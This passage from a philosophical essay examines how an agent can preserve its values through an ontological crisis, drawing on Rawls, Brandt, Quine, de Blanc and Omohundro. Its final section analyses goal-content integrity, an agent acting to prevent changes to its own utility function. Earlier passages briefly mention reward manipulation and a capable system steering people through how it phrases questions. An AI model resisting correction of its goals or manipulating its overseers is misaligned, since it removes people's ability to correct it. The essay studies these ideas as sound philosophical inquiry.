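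An agent's past choices are a natural candidate for the data, because nobody can alter them. Their descriptions can change, since "I warmed the room" uses the old theory's concepts. But an agent that recorded the signals it sent to its heater could interpret the same record under any theory.

Choices count against a utility function only when we combine them with assumptions about what the person believed. In 1854, water from a pump in Broad Street in London spread cholera. A widow who had moved to Hampstead liked the taste so much that she had the water brought to her, and it killed her. She didn't know it was polluted, so her choices show only that she preferred its taste. They would conflict with a utility function that puts clean water above polluted water only if she had known which was which.

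Once we make this allowance, past choices are good evidence of someone's old values, which is useful because people don't have their utility functions written down. But a survivor who adopted new values after the epidemic wouldn't be denying that she had made the old choices. She could agree that they show she has changed.

### Considered judgements

John Rawls made considered judgements central to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). These are judgements that we make calmly, with adequate information and nothing to gain. We look for principles that fit them, and where the two conflict we revise one or the other until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Someone might start with the principle that courts should do whatever prevents the most crime. She then notices that the principle would sometimes allow courts to jail an innocent man to calm a mob. If she is more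 confident that this would be wrong than that the principle is right, she has to change the principle.

In 1979, Norman Daniels argued for a wide version of the method, which also includes background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. A new ontology can enter the method as one of these theories. Parfit, for example, thought that his reductive view of persons gave us some reason to care less about how benefits are divided between different people. We might therefore have to revise a judgement about fairness because of a theory about persons.

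Richard Brandt, who was honoured in the volume containing Quine's essay, attacked the whole method in the same year. He argued that making beliefs fit together gives us a reason to accept them only if some of them were already credible for some other reason. A novel can be consistent and still be fiction. We have an independent reason to trust our eyes, because we know roughly how they work. Brandt saw no comparable reason to trust considered judgements, which may just come from a prejudiced upbringing.

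Daniels replied that it may be too early to demand an explanation of how moral judgement works. People trusted their eyes for thousands of years before anyone had a sound theory of vision, and they needed their eyes to develop it. That is true, but people also found food and avoided cliffs by trusting their eyes, so they had some evidence that their eyes were reliable. It is harder to name a similar success that would show that a moral judgement was reliable, unless we judge the success by the same morality.

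Brandt's objection is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know which values are true than for someone who wants to carry her own values into a new theory. Suppose a mother learns some neuroscience, and a friend proposes that her daughter's headaches no longer matter because they are only activity in nerve cells. The mother's firm judgement that they do matter is a good reason for her to reject the proposal. She doesn't need to show that the judgement tracks the truth, because she was trying to find out what to want, and the judgement is her own.

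Considered judgements can count against a utility function, but they aren't fixed, because Rawls's method allows us to revise any of them. Two mothers could start with the same judgement and reach different equilibria, one by rejecting the friend's proposal and the other by deciding that she had been sentimental about headaches.

### Feelings that came before any theory

A baby dislikes the cold before it has a theory of heat. Yudkowsky advised people whose theory of value had collapsed to go back to feelings like this one. Some feelings survive a change of belief well, as the Tibetan monastics' fear of losing the self suggests. Others depend entirely on belief, such as the fear of a snake in the grass, which disappears when we see that it is a rope.

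Moral feelings are often closer to the fear of the snake. Sinclair thinks this is the weak point in White's account, because White himself describes moral principles as connecting what we see to what we feel about it, so the feelings can't be a foundation in the way that sensations are. Sinclair would still weigh them alongside the rest of what we believe.

The account of values in Quine's essay suggests a further problem, since a value we use to check a new theory may itself come from the old one. Quine held that we are born liking some things and disliking others. We then learn that one kind of event tends to lead to another that we prize, and in time we may prize the first kind for itself. He called this the transmutation of means into ends. Imagine a boy who is taught in the 1840s the miasma theory, that foul air carries disease, and grows up with a horror of bad smells. By 1890 he accepts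 that bacteria cause disease, but the smell of a stable still horrifies him. The horror now seems to him a simple feeling that needs no theory. If he used it to check his new ideas about public health, he would be checking them against the miasma theory.

The agent in de Blanc's example can't use this anchor because it has a function from states to numbers but no underlying feelings.

### The agent's own inputs

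An agent's inputs stay fixed when its theory changes, but de Blanc refused to define utility over them because they are only a proxy for what the agent's makers want. He adds that an agent may try to manipulate the system that supplies its reward. He says that people and animals rely only partly on rewards of this kind. The inputs also stay fixed only as long as the agent's body does, and de Blanc leaves open what should happen when someone replaces its sensors.

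Inputs could have a more modest use in comparing two utility functions that refer to something other than inputs. Suppose an agent has kept its thermometer readings from a thousand winter evenings, and on one evening the reading was 20 degrees. The old theory gave a probability of 0.98 that the room was warm, which was worth 10, so the evening was worth 9.8. The agent can now use its new theory to work out which quantum states are probable given the same reading, and apply the proposed new function to them. If the result on the same scale is 4, the agent has discovered that the two functions disagree about an ordinary evening, without deciding what atoms are.

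This check would catch many bad translations before they did any harm. It would miss any change that leaves no trace in the readings, such as swapping the widow's wedding ring for a perfect copy. It can show that the new function differs from the old one, but it gives no reason to think the old one was right.

### Asking the people concerned

An artificial agent usually has people around it who can object. The programmer who wanted a warm room can complain that it is freezing without knowing either theory of heat. If the agent's job is to give her what she wants, its utility function can be false, just as the economist's description of the shopper can, and her complaint is evidence that it is. This is the one case in which evidence from outside the agent contradicts a utility function that has dropped an old preference.

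Her verdicts can change, though. She may learn that warm, damp air encourages mould and start asking for 17 degrees. The agent then has to work out whether she has new information or new values. Unlike a thermometer's readings, her answers may also depend on how the agent phrases its questions, which was Armstrong's worry about a very capable system.

If several people are involved, their verdicts may conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives the example of capital punishment. Two people can agree that it doesn't deter anyone and still disagree about whether it is justified, because one thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its effects. Feleppa (2001), in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, describes Quine's complaint that ethics lacks the empirical checkpoints at which such disputes could end. An agent that served both people would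 need a rule for combining their verdicts, and they might disagree about the rule as well.

Asking people also shifts the original problem to them without solving it. When the programmer herself learns a new theory and wonders what to want, there is nobody else whose wishes she is supposed to describe, so she has nobody to ask for the answer. Friends can remind her of what she used to care about, which may help a great deal, but she can reply that she has changed her mind.

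### Reasons to keep a present goal

Perhaps an agent doesn't need outside evidence, because its present goals already give it a reason to keep them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered its utility function so that it enjoyed burning books, it would later destroy the books it now wants to protect. The agent would consider this a disaster by its present values, so it would try to prevent the change. Nick Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity.

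The agent with the temperature goal might value a warm night at 10 and a cold one at 0. If it keeps its utility function, it expects 90 of the next 100 nights to be warm, for a total of 900. If it becomes indifferent to warmth, it expects only 20 warm nights, for a total of 200. It should therefore keep its function.

In an ontological crisis the agent can't do this sum, because its old utility function assigns no values to the quantum states it now forecasts. If it had a translation map φ, it could calculate both totals again, but then the argument would support a translation the agent had already chosen.

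Choosing the translation earlier, while the agent is still undecided between the theories, doesn't help. Suppose the agent gives the old theory a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.4, and has to commit to one of two translations. If the old theory is true, the agent will never need a translation, so both choices are worth the same. If the new theory is true, the old function doesn't assign a value to either choice. The agent's present goals therefore give it no preference between the two.

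The argument works better in ordinary conditions. Classical physics still predicts the temperature of a living room very accurately, so an agent that no longer believes classical physics can keep using it there, as engineers use Newtonian mechanics. The agent can then predict that an indifferent successor would leave the room cold, which is worse by the standard the agent has always used. This relies on a translation, because the agent treats the old description of the room as close enough to the new one. But it gives the agent a reason to keep its old preferences in just the range where value correspondence requires it to, and no reason to extend them in any particular way beyond that range.

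Also, only an agent that currently has the goal has this reason to protect it. An agent that had already become indifferent to warmth would have an equally good reason to protect its indifference, so the argument gives that agent no reason to think the change was a mistake.

De Blanc suggests that programmers could write the utility function for one ontology that they understand, and have it translated automatically into a family of others before they switch the agent on. When the agent later changed its theory to another in the family, it would already have values for the new states, and its present goals would give it a reason to keep those values. The programmers would still have to choose the method of translation by some standard of their own, and the agent would face the same crisis if it adopted a theory outside the family.
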